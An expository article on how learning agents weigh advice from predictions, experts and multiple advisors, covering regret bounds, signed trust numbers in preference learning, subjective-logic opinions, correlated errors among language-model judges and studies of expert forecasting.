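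The remaining errors matter only if they can mislead the agent about which action is best. Golowich and Moitra collect the actions with such errors in a "fooling set", F. It contains any inferior action whose predicted value is at least as high as the true value of the best action, and the best action itself if its predicted value is too high. Any other error is harmless, however large. For example, if a move into a hole is worth 0 and the best move is worth 1, a prediction of 0.9 for the hole is badly wrong but doesn't put that move in F.

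The algorithm limits the predictions using the agent's experience. In the single-state version, the agent keeps a plausible range for the value of each action, which narrows as it collects rewards. If the prediction is 0.9 and the range is 0.4 to 0.6, the agent uses 0.6. It then chooses the action with the highest adjusted prediction. This corrects overestimates, because the agent tries the overrated action and the range for that action narrows. An underestimate of the best action is harder to correct, since the agent could settle on the second-best action and never learn of its mistake. The agent therefore uses a fraction λ of its moves, at the start, to explore without relying on the predictions.

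The parameter λ, which the designer has to choose in advance, determines how much the agent gains from good predictions and loses from bad ones. The table omits logarithms and factors that depend on episode length.

| Predictions | Limit on regret | At λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | √(SAT) | √(SAT) |
| Distillation | √(λSAT) + √(\|F\|T) | 0.1√(SAT) + √(\|F\|T) |
| Arbitrary | √(SAT/λ) | 10√(SAT) |

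With a distillation, the main part of the agent's total loss depends on the number of misleading entries, |F|, rather than on all the states and actions. With arbitrary predictions, even malicious ones, the limit on total loss is ten times higher than with no predictions. That limit still grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per move shrinks towards zero.

These formulas describe how regret grows, but they are far too loose to predict its size on a particular task. The table omits factors including the fifth power of the episode length, under the square root. On the 12×12 lake, 10,000 episodes of up to 100 moves make up to a million moves. With one misleading entry, the second term alone is then as much as √(100⁵ × 1,000,000), or 100 million, although regret on that lake cannot exceed 10,000. Golowich and Moitra say they did not try to optimise these factors.

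### How much an expert's results can reveal

Sometimes an agent can see how well an expert does without hearing the expert's opinion. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees the outcomes of an expert's actions but not the actions themselves. These outcomes are closer to evidence than to opinion, but the learner has to work out what they mean.

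The problem has a single state. The learner starts with a list of possible worlds, each specifying what every action would produce, and a probability for each world. It uses Thompson sampling, which means that it draws a world at random according to those probabilities, takes the action that would be best there, and updates the probabilities from the result. If it sees a set of expert outcomes D before it starts, its expected regret satisfies

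E[regret] ≤ C √(T × [H(A\*) − I(A\*; D)])

C is a constant that depends on the problem. H(A\*), the entropy of the best action, measures the learner's initial uncertainty about which action is best. I(A\*; D), the mutual information, is the average amount by which the expert's outcomes reduce that uncertainty.

With 16 actions that are equally likely to be best, the entropy is 4 bits. Expert data that provide 2 bits of information, enough to narrow the choice to four actions, lower the upper limit on regret by 29%. Three bits halve the limit, and all 4 bits reduce it to zero. The theorem covers only this limit, and the regret itself may fall by more or less, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that agents reduce their regret by exactly the amount of useful information in the data.

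Even a flawless expert's results can be useless to a learner who doesn't see which actions the expert takes. If one of 16 slot machines pays out 80% of the time and an expert always plays it, a learner who sees only that the expert wins 80% of the time learns nothing about which machine it is. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call such cases "symmetric worlds", meaning that the best action gives the same pattern of outcomes whichever action it is. In their simulations with 500 possible worlds and 50 actions, expert data did not help in symmetric worlds. In worlds where the patterns differed slightly, 2,000 expert outcomes brought regret almost to zero from the start. Five outcomes were enough when the best action in the true world always gave the same result.

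Another learner can process only one result per step, either its own or the expert's. It estimates how much it would learn about the best action from each source and picks the more informative one. In the slightly different worlds, this reduced regret by about 10% at step 2,000 compared with learning from either source alone.

All of this assumes that the expert takes the best action. If the expert sometimes makes random mistakes and the learner doesn't allow for them, learning usually only slows down. An adversarial expert can do more harm by producing outcomes that fit a different world. Once the share of misleading outcomes passes a certain threshold, the learner becomes confident of the wrong answer and keeps losing reward at a steady rate.

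To guard against this, the learner can treat the expert's habits as another unknown. It starts with a range of beliefs about how often the expert takes each action and updates these along with its beliefs about the world. It needs no separate rule for when to distrust the expert. If the expert seems to act almost at random, the expert's next outcome would give little information about the best action, so the learner uses its own result instead.

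Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested this with an expert who took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. In worlds where the best action always gave the same result, a learner that assumed a perfect expert had persistently high regret, while one that modelled the expert's habits learned to rely on its own experience. The first learner failed because a perfect expert in the true world would get the same result every time. The first different result therefore made it give the true world a probability of 0, which no later evidence could raise. Advice at u = 0 in subjective logic has the same effect on a move.

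The safeguard works only if the expert's habits do not change and the true world is on the learner's list of possible worlds. The expert may choose bad actions, but the outcomes must be real.

### Irreversible mistakes and a mistaken reward

These guarantees don't prevent the agent from making mistakes while it learns. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy but doesn't limit what the agent does before finding it. PIES gives advice its full weight in the first episode, when the agent has no experience to weigh against it, so if the advisor mistakes a hole for the goal, the agent will probably fall in. On the lake, a fall only ends the episode, but a robot that falls down a stairwell may be too damaged to try again.

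Regret bounds limit the total of such losses but do not prevent individual ones. Golowich and Moitra assume that every episode starts afresh, so a mistake in one episode cannot damage the agent's chances in later ones. Their bound on average loss becomes small only because the agent can keep trying. A person harmed in an early episode does not benefit from better results in later ones.

The guarantees also assume that the reward is correct. Suppose an advisor knows that crossing a certain patch of ice will break it and endanger the next skater, but the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, whatever happens to the ice. If the designer turns the warning into potentials, the best policy is still to cross. PIES would let the agent avoid the patch for a while and then phase the warning out. Both methods therefore keep good advice out of the final policy when it conflicts with the reward, just as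 they do bad advice.

A learner that infers how much to trust an expert has a related problem, because it judges the expert's actions by the same reward. If the expert avoids the fragile ice, the learner counts this as repeatedly missing the best action and lowers its trust in the expert.

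## How can an agent learn which advisors to trust?

To find out how reliable an advisor is, an agent needs something to check the advice against. If the task gives a reward, the agent can follow the advice and see how much reward it gets. If it doesn't, the agent can only compare its advisors with one another, which misleads it when most of them make the same mistake.

### A reward learned from comparisons

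Some tasks have no usable reward. It is hard to put a number on how well a simulated figure walks, but most people can watch two short clips and say which walk is better. Preference-based reinforcement learning works out a reward from such choices. The usual model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each clip i a hidden score R_i. It assumes that a person prefers clip i to clip j with probability

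P(i over j) = σ(R_i − R_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two clips have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses either one is 0.5. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives it 0.88. A program adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A neural network usually computes each score by adding up a reward for every step in the clip, so it can also score clips that nobody has compared. The agent can train on those rewards as if they came from the task.

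*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out several assumptions of the model. One is that preferences are consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that it doesn't matter who answered, which is false when some advisors are more reliable than others.

### One trust number per expert

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, drop that last assumption. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives each expert k a trust number α_k (unrelated to the learning rate α) and multiplies the difference in scores by it:

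P(expert k prefers i to j) = σ(α_k(R_i − R_j))

Suppose clip i currently leads clip j by 2. The last two columns show how much the expert's answer raises or lowers that lead, before the program multiplies the change by its learning rate.

| α_k | Probability that the expert prefers i | Push if the expert prefers i | Push if the expert prefers j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | +0.12 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
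| −1 | 0.12 | −0.88 | +0.12 |

When α_k = 1, the program takes the expert's votes at face value, and an unexpected vote changes the scores much more than an expected one. When α_k = 0, the expert's votes have no effect. When α_k = −1, the program reverses the expert's votes, so a vote for j has the same effect as a vote for i would have at α_k = 1.

The program learns the trust numbers from the same answers. If α_k is 0 and clip i leads by 2, a vote for i raises α_k by 1 and a vote for j lowers it by 1, again before multiplying by the learning rate. An expert who usually agrees with the current scores therefore gains trust, and one who usually contradicts them ends up with a negative trust number. If an expert answers at random, the changes tend to cancel out.

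With a trust number, an expert's accuracy depends on how hard the question is, whereas Advise assumes a fixed accuracy C. An expert with α_k = 1 picks the better clip 88% of the time when the lead is 2, but only 62% when it is 0.5.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

The program judges the experts by scores that it gets from those same experts. Suppose clip A shows an agent reaching the goal on the frozen lake and clip B shows it falling into a hole. Three experts prefer A and a fourth prefers B. These answers are consistent with the three experts being right and the fourth wrong, but also with the reverse.

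| Explanation | Lead of A over B | Trust in the first three | Trust in the fourth | Probability of each expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal is better | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| Falling in is better | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0.88 |

Reversing the sign of every score and every trust number leaves their products unchanged. Both versions will therefore always predict the experts' comparisons equally well, so more comparisons from the same experts cannot show which version is right. The difference matters a great deal, because an agent trained on the reversed scores would head for the holes. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this sign is the only ambiguity that affects behaviour, provided the experts' comparisons overlap enough and the largest trust number has a fixed size.

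TriTrust uses its starting values to determine the sign. All scores start at 0 and all experts start with equal trust, so the first correction weights every expert's answers equally, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. If honest experts outnumber reversed ones, the scores start to move in the right direction. That raises the honest experts' trust numbers, which moves the scores further in that direction.

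The method therefore needs reliable experts to outnumber adversarial ones, a condition Hosseini and colleagues call a reliable majority. The name is slightly misleading, because the reliable experts can be a minority of the whole group. People who answer at random favour neither side, so in principle two reliable experts are enough against one adversary and seven guessers.

The experts' answers can't show whether this condition holds. One comparison with a known answer, such as that the goal is better than the hole, would also determine the sign, but Hosseini and colleagues leave such outside checks to later work.

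### Simulated experts and real ones

Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method without an agent, on artificial clips with known scores. They ran each mixture of four simulated experts 200 times and counted a run as correct if the correlation between the learned and true scores was above 0.5.

| Experts | Correct when scores start at 0 | Correct when scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
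| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With large random starting scores, the program first trusts whichever experts happen to agree with those scores, but the scores don't have to start at exactly 0. When they started at about the size a standard neural network produces, at least 92% of runs were still correct in every mixture where reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones.

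The researchers then tried all 66 mixtures of ten experts. When reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, about 99% of runs that started from 0 were correct. With equal numbers of each, results were close to chance, and with more reversed experts than reliable ones, the program learned the reversed reward.

In the tests with agents, each of four simulated experts compared a separate set of clips. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole. When three experts were reliable and the fourth gave reversed answers, TriTrust's agent succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent that received the true reward. RIME, which filters out suspicious answers, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust, and PEBBLE, which treats all experts alike, almost never succeeded. On a running task, TriTrust scored about 800, and the best of these other methods scored 570. The gaps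 were smaller when the fourth expert answered at random instead.

PEBBLE failed even though three in four experts were reliable. Only one expert judged each pair, so nobody could outvote a reversed answer, and the agent chose its later behaviour using a reward that already contained those mistakes. If many experts had judged every pair, the correct answers would have outnumbered the reversed ones.

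A reversed expert can be more useful than a guesser, because an inverted answer still carries information. On a walking task with two reliable experts and two guessers, the agent scored 533 after 500 comparisons when the fifth expert was reversed and 263 when it was another guesser. These are averages of only five runs. Reversed experts did better in three of four such pairings, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

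People who are consistently wrong are probably much rarer in practice than in these simulations. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal et al., 2026) applied the same kind of signed trust number to 4,091 real crowdworkers, who had made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. Learning whom to trust raised accuracy from 79.01% to only 79.21%. There was less to gain because the creators of the dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When simulated guessers and adversaries were added until they made up 44% of the workers, the plain Bradley-Terry model got substantially worse, while the models with signed trust held up best. For ordinary groups of people, estimating trust therefore seems to be mainly a safeguard against bad batches of advisors.

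An advisor may also get a negative trust number because they want something different from the others. If three advisors judge routes across the lake by speed and the fourth by distance from the holes, the fourth will often contradict the others without making any mistakes. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting such a person's advice could override a legitimate minority view. More comparisons of the same kind may not help either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that choices between two options cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary.

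### Trust earned by agreeing

Subjective logic offers another way to keep track of trust. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, use it for the agent's opinion of each trainer, not for the advice itself as Dagenais and David do. If a trainer has p units of favourable evidence and n units of unfavourable evidence, then

b = p/(p + n + 2)

d = n/(p + n + 2)

u = 2/(p + n + 2)

A new trainer has an uncertainty u of 1 and, with a base rate of 0.5, a trust value of 0.5. After eight units of favourable evidence and two of unfavourable evidence, u falls to 0.17 and the trust value rises to 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.75. Because u depends on the trainer's record, it is better founded than a value that the designer assumes or calculates from distance.

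The method's weak point is that it ​judges each trainer's record against the group's own verdict, because Guo and colleagues designed it for agents that get no reliable reward from the task. After each move, the trainers say "good" or "bad". The program combines Bayes' rule with a vote weighted by trust, relying more on the vote while it has little information about the trainers.

Suppose three trainers each have the record above, and two say "good" while one says "bad". The program gives "good" a probability of 0.736 and "bad" 0.264, so it rewards the agent. It then adds the difference, 0.472, to the favourable evidence for the two trainers who agreed with the verdict and to the unfavourable evidence for the third. If the move was actually bad, the third trainer loses trust despite having judged it correctly.

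Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers are better than chance. This is stricter than TriTrust's condition when there are many guessers, since two reliable experts among ten would not be a majority.

In simulations with 50 trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the method was usually more accurate than ordinary voting, especially when some trainers were much better than others. Ordinary voting was slightly better when all trainers had the same accuracy, below 75%, because there were no differences to learn. In a 10×10 grid task, five trainers with an average accuracy of 70% brought the agent's policy about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for a single trainer.

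### Experts in only part of the task

A single trust value per advisor hides how the advisor's accuracy varies between states. Suppose an advisor is right 95% of the time in one quarter of the lake and guesses elsewhere. Its overall accuracy is 61%, so the agent will give the advisor too little weight in that quarter and too much everywhere else.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) measured how much an agent could gain by knowing each advisor's field. They simulated four advisors who compared clips. Each advisor was reliable in one region and less reliable further from it. The table gives the average final reward and standard deviation over five runs.

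| Who answers each question | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The teacher who knows most about it | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The improvement in walking is large and clear. The evidence from the balancing task is much weaker because there were few runs and their results varied widely.

Some questions fall outside every teacher's expertise, such as those comparing a clip from the first teacher's region with one from the second's. When the program favoured questions about similar clips, the average for walking rose to 950, but the average for balancing fell to 580. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest that the program may learn too little from comparisons of similar clips.

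Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the program each teacher's reliability on every question, so it did not have to discover this expertise. Their results therefore show how valuable the knowledge would be, but they left the problem of acquiring it to later work.

An agent with a real reward can acquire it by trying the advisors out. Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that learn alongside other agents and keep two tables. One holds the usual values of moves. The other estimates, for each state, how much reward the agent would collect if it obeyed a given advisor from then on. Leaving out the other agents' moves, on which the estimates also depend, the update is

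Q(s, advisor) ← Q(s, advisor) + α[r + γQ(s′, advisor) − Q(s, advisor)]

As before, α is the learning rate. These estimates are unreliable at first, so the agent initially gives weight to agreement among advisors. The score for each recommended move is the highest value among the advisors who recommend it, plus the sum of the values of the other advisors who recommend it divided by the number of visits to that state.

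Suppose one advisor, with a value of 0.6, recommends "left", while two others, with values of 0.4 each, recommend "right". On the first visit, "right" scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the agent goes right. By the third visit, "right" scores 0.4 + 0.4/3 = 0.53, so the agent follows the best advisor and goes left.

The formula counts agreement against a move when the advisors' values are negative, as they can be in a game where losing deducts a point. If two advisors with values of −0.4 recommend the same move, it scores −0.8 on the first visit and ranks below a move that only one advisor, with a value of −0.6, recommends.

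Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on *Pommerman*, a game in which players try to blow each other up with bombs. In one experiment, each of four advisors had mastered a different skill, such as escaping from the enemy, and gave almost random advice about everything else. The agents trained for 50,000 games and then played 1,000 without advice. They did better than both the agents trained with the competing methods and the advisors' average. The result was similar when the four advisors together lacked some of the skills needed to win, so the agents had to learn those skills from play.

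Counting agreement helped little with these specialists because they seldom recommended the same move. The agent benefited more from the separate table of advisor values. Counting agreement was more useful in another experiment, where three competent advisors could outvote a fourth who always advised at random.

Even that table undervalues specialists because it estimates the result of obeying one advisor for the rest of the game. An expert in escaping gets a low value if its near-random advice after the escape loses the game. An earlier method avoided this by assuming that the agent would take over after one move, but the agent also plays badly early in training, so the method's estimates were poor then too.

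### When a total takes the place of an average

The way an agent scores its advisors can also distort its choice between them. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, trained five programs to reach the same goal on a grid, each with different rewards, and let a new agent choose which one to consult. In 93% of its choices, the agent consulted the program trained with the lowest reward for reaching the goal.

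| Teacher | Reward for the goal | Reward per step | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | −0.1 | 1.49% |
| Low penalty | 10 | −0.01 | 5.35% for these three together |
| Balanced | 10 | −0.1 | |
| High penalty | 10 | −1 | |
| Conservative | 5 | −0.05 | 93.16% |

The agent always chose the teacher with the highest total of past rewards. Mesto and Cruz explain that most early attempts fail, so teachers with small penalties keep higher totals. The teacher with the highest total then gets more chances to add to it.

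Ranking teachers by total reward favours those consulted most often. A teacher consulted 50 times for a reward of 0.1 each time has a total of 5, while one consulted twice for a reward of 1 each has a total of only 2. Ranking by average reward would put the second teacher first. Mesto and Cruz report no test of a rule based on averages.

They interpret the result as a preference for safe, consistent teachers, but the rewards in the table don't support this. The low-penalty teacher had a smaller penalty and a larger goal reward than the conservative one, so by their account it should have won. The conservative teacher's rewards are also exactly half of the balanced teacher's. Halving every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so apart from any difference in the penalty for running out of time, these two learned the same task.

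An accidental early lead can't fully explain the result either, because it would favour different teachers in different runs, and the same teacher dominated in 24 of the 25 settings. The teachers had trained from different starting tiles and with different amounts of random exploration, so the winner may have given better advice. The experiment is much stronger evidence for being wary of running totals than for a general preference for caution.

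### Errors that advisors share

Agreement among advisors is good evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. If three advisors are each right 80% of the time about whether a tile is a hole, and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time. If all three read the same old map, a unanimous answer is right 80% of the time, and the agent can't tell from that answer alone which case it is in.

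Estimating trust can make this worse. If a fourth advisor has seen the lake, TriTrust lowers that advisor's trust number whenever their answer contradicts the map. If the map is wrong about most of the comparisons, the program will eventually reverse the answers of the only advisor who has seen the lake.

The best measurements of shared error come from language models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth about

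k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a majority of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine members were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent judges would have all been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But such shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

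Giving more weight to the more reliable judges closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the program knew the correct answers. A program can use trust numbers to decide which advisor to favour, but not to find the correct answer when all the advisors have made the same mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

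An agent that keeps only its most accurate advisors may end up with a group that makes similar errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models, and among those that share a developer or a base design.

To detect an error that all its advisors share, an agent needs information from outside the group, such as an observed result or an advisor with a separate source. For example, if every advisor says a hole is safe ice, the agent can learn that they are wrong by falling in once.

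## How does an early opinion compare with later evidence?

An agent needs a way to decide how many of its own results outweigh an advisor's initial opinion. Subjective logic provides a rule for converting between opinions and observations. The agent can then treat the advisor's opinion as a short record of earlier trials and add its own results to that record.

### An opinion counted in observations

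Suppose r observations support a statement and s observations go against it. Jøsang converts them into an opinion in the same way as Guo and colleagues turn a trainer's record into trust, with an uncertainty of

u = W/(r + s + W)

W is called the prior weight and is normally 2. With that value, r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u, so an opinion with uncertainty u counts as

r + s = 2(1 − u)/u

| Uncertainty u | Equivalent observations |
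|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 18 |
| 0 | unlimited |

The remark about the nearer hole, with d = 0.5 and u = 0.5, is therefore worth two bad outcomes and no good ones.

Counting observations also distinguishes an advisor who knows nothing from one who has found the odds to be even, whereas David and Dagenais's program treats them alike. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) calls the first condition vacuity and the second dissonance. An opinion with b = 0.4, d = 0.4 and u = 0.2 represents four successes and four failures. With a base rate of 0.5, ten successes in a row raise the estimated chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75 for an agent with that opinion, and from 0.5 to 0.92 for an agent with no opinion.

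An opinion with zero uncertainty (u = 0) counts as unlimited evidence. Dagenais and David represent even the untrained policy this way. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) excludes such opinions as unrealistic.

The number of observations an opinion counts as depends on a convention. Jøsang sets W to 2 because a person with no evidence and a base rate of 0.5 then regards every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* derives a similar formula with an adjustable constant in place of the 2, and describes the constant as a soft threshold for how much evidence it takes to start forming an opinion. If the constant were 10, an opinion with u = 0.5 would count as ten observations instead of two. An advisor who claims to be "half sure" hasn't specified the constant, so the designer has to choose it.

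The formula also undervalues evidence that can settle a fact at once. When the ice is not slippery, a single fall proves that a tile is a hole. After that fall, the formula gives u = 0.67 and, with the lake's base rate of 0.25, still leaves a probability of 0.17 that the tile is good. Jøsang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about how often something happens, as with a die that may be loaded, from uncertainty about a single fact, such as who killed President Kennedy. The formula counts trials, which suits the first kind better.

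### Overturning a wrong opinion

In an example of the first kind of question, an agent can choose between a familiar option, which it knows succeeds half the time, and a new one. An advisor rates the new option +1 on the five-point scale, with u = 0.2. The conversion gives b = 0.6 and d = 0.2, and the base rate is 0.5. The predicted probability of success is therefore 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7, and the opinion counts as six successes and two failures.

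The base rate contributes one more success and one more failure, which makes seven successes in ten. If the agent then tries the new option n times and succeeds k times, its estimate is

(7 + k)/(10 + n)

Suppose the advisor is wrong and the true rate is 0.4. On average k is 0.4n, so the estimate reaches 0.5 when 7 + 0.4n = 5 + 0.5n, which gives n = 20. Until then the agent passes over the better option. The table gives the average estimate after n trials for an agent that starts with the opinion and for one that starts with no evidence.

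| Trials | True rate 0.4, with opinion | True rate 0.4, without | True rate 0.7, with opinion | True rate 0.7, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The 20 trials are an average with a wide spread. The estimate falls to 0.5 as soon as the agent has had four more failures than successes. This happens after only four trials 13% of the time, but the standard deviation is about 22 trials, so some agents persist for 50 or more.

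Those 20 trials cost little. Each one loses 0.1 of a success on average, which makes two successes in all. A worse error would cost no more, because the agent would notice it sooner. If the true rate were 0.1, the agent would lose 0.4 per trial but would give up after five trials on average, again losing two successes. In general, an agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate loses about

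(2/u) × (P − c)

where P is the opinion's prediction and c is the known success rate of the alternative. The advisor's stated certainty therefore matters more than the size of the mistake. With the same rating of +1 and a true rate of 0.4, the wrong opinion lasts about 5 trials at u = 0.5, 45 at u = 0.1 and 495 at u = 0.01. At u = 0 it lasts for ever.

All of this applies to an advisor who is too hopeful. Suppose instead that the advisor rates the new option −1, which predicts a success rate of 0.3, and the true rate is 0.7. Ten trials would be enough to raise the average estimate to 0.5, but an agent that always follows its estimates would never try the new option. If it tries the new option on one attempt in 20 as a precaution, it needs about 200 attempts to collect ten trials and loses about 38 successes. For the same stated uncertainty, the agent therefore loses 19 times as many successes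 when the advisor is too pessimistic as when the advisor is too hopeful.

### What a correct opinion is worth

If the true rate is 0.7, the advisor is right and the opinion protects the agent from early bad luck. An agent without the opinion starts with both options estimated at 0.5. Suppose it tries the new option once and then drops it whenever the estimate is no better than 0.5. The first trial fails 30% of the time, and in another 30% of cases it succeeds but later failures bring the estimate back to 0.5. The agent therefore abandons the better option 60% of the time and loses about 120 successes on average over 1,000 attempts. With the opinion, the agent starts with a margin of four successes, abandons the better option only 3.4% of the time, and loses about 7 successes on average.

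However, this agent gives up on a new option unusually quickly. An agent with no advisor could commit to trying the new option 20 times. At a true rate of 0.7, it would get more than ten successes 95% of the time and would then keep the better option. At a true rate of 0.4, it would lose two successes over the 20 trials, the same number as with the wrong opinion. Most of the benefit in this example comes from testing the new option for longer, which an agent can do without an advisor. Advice adds more when the agent has too many options to test each one 20 times, or when it cannot collect results until it finds a narrow route, as on the 12×12 lake.

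### Do opinions really come first?

The case for using opinions this way depends on the opinions arriving early. Dagenais and David make that claim in their first study of the frozen lake, where they call guidance by opinion a more efficient and economical alternative. They support it with *Driving Requirements Evolution by Engineers' Opinions* (Dagenais and David, 2024), which considers innovative designs that conflict with the current engineering requirements, the written statements of what a product must do. An engineer may suspect that such a design is good and the requirement out of date before anyone can prove it. The paper uses subjective logic to warn those in charge of requirements that a change may be needed.

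The paper's abstract says that opinions about a new design "emerge earlier than hard evidence can be produced" and that this could save time and costs. It describes a formal framework but mentions no measured saving. The claim about timing is true almost by definition, since a person can offer an opinion without running a trial. The saving has to be tested, because it depends on how long it takes to collect the opinions, how often they are wrong and what people do with them.

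The lake experiments do not test this comparison either, because every advisor gave advice before the first episode. David and Dagenais write only that early uncertain advice "might be" more valuable than late certain advice, depending on the problem. Their results allow a rough comparison. An agent with fully certain advice about the holes and the goal succeeded in 99% of episodes, and an agent with the same advice at u = 0.4 succeeded in 52%. If certain advice works equally well whenever it arrives, it could arrive as late as episode 4,700 of 10,000 and still produce as many total successes as the uncertain advice given at the start.

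| Uncertainty of the early advice | Latest useful arrival of certain advice, oracle with 20% quota | Latest useful arrival, human with 10% quota |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | episode 1,000 | episode 1,300 |
| 0.4 | episode 4,700 | episode 3,700 |
| 0.6 | episode 7,800 | episode 6,400 |
| 0.8 | episode 9,500 | episode 8,800 |

On this estimate, certain advice would have to arrive in the first tenth or so of training to do better than early advice at u = 0.2. At u = 0.8, an agent could wait through most of training for certain advice and do no worse. The calculation ignores any successes before the certain advice arrives, and counting them would favour waiting slightly more. So would allowing for realistic errors in the early advice, because the "uncertain" advisors on the lake were right about every hole. An agent can also use the early advice and switch when something better arrives, provided the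 early advice has not done lasting harm. Results in one setting of those experiments suggested that such harm is possible but did not establish it.

Collecting opinions from a panel of experts can also take longer than collecting data, though a single expert may answer quickly. In 2015, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran a large online experiment and asked academics to predict its results. The experiment took three weeks. They designed the prediction survey to take 15 minutes, but they sent the invitations in July, sent two rounds of reminders, and had the forecasts by September.

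### How well experts predict results

The same project measured how accurate the predictions were. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid nearly 10,000 people to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each person received one of 18 versions of the instructions, with about 550 people per version. Some versions offered money per point, and others relied on motives such as charity or comparison with other people. The researchers showed 208 economists and psychologists the average scores for three versions and asked them to predict the other 15. The experts could win a prize for accuracy, and the researchers did not look at the full results until the forecasts were in.

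The average forecast was good, with a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and an average error of 93 points, about 5% of a typical score. But it understated the differences between versions, differing by only 53 points for every 100-point difference in the actual scores. Individual experts were much less accurate, with an average error of 169 points, and 96% of them did worse than the average forecast.

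| Forecasts averaged | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 |
| 20 | 99 |
| All 208 | 93 |

If the experts' errors had been independent, averaging five forecasts would have cut the error to about 76 points and averaging all 208 to about 12. The actual figures fit a correlation of about 0.3 between any two experts' errors. By the formula that Kohli applied to language-model judges, 208 experts with that correlation are equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones, and five are equivalent to 2.3. An agent that counted each expert's opinion as a separate set of observations would therefore be far too confident. It would credit five advisors at u = 0.2 with 40 observations, when the figure should be nearer 18.

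Credentials did not identify the best forecasters. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and citations, field, having published on the topic and experience with the online platform made no difference. Students and online workers predicted the scores less accurately than the academics but ranked the versions just as well. The online workers' average ranking correlated more closely with the true order (0.95) than the experts' did (0.83). DellaVigna and Pope connect this with psychological findings that people judge relative size better than absolute size. An agent that only needs to choose the better of two moves may therefore get good advice from people whose numerical estimates would mislead it.

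A short test identified good forecasters better than a CV did. Accuracy in forecasting one simple version of the experiment, which paid people for their points, strongly predicted accuracy on the rest, especially among non-experts. When DellaVigna and Pope used such measures to select the top fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students, that group beat the academics by 15% on forecasts not used in the selection. Selecting among the academics improved accuracy less.

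Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method for weighting experts using test questions. Each expert first gives ranges for several questions whose answers the organisers already know. If the ranges are supposed to contain the truth 90% of the time, an expert whose ranges contain it in only four of ten cases is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 tests. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are reliable and narrow, and can give no weight to those who fail the test. The keypress results support the principle for mixed groups of forecasters, but suggest smaller gains among people who are already experts.

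Forecasts of many other studies show a similar pattern. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well, although forecasters tended to overestimate them. Expertise in a field again did not improve accuracy, but people who did well on one study tended to do well on others.

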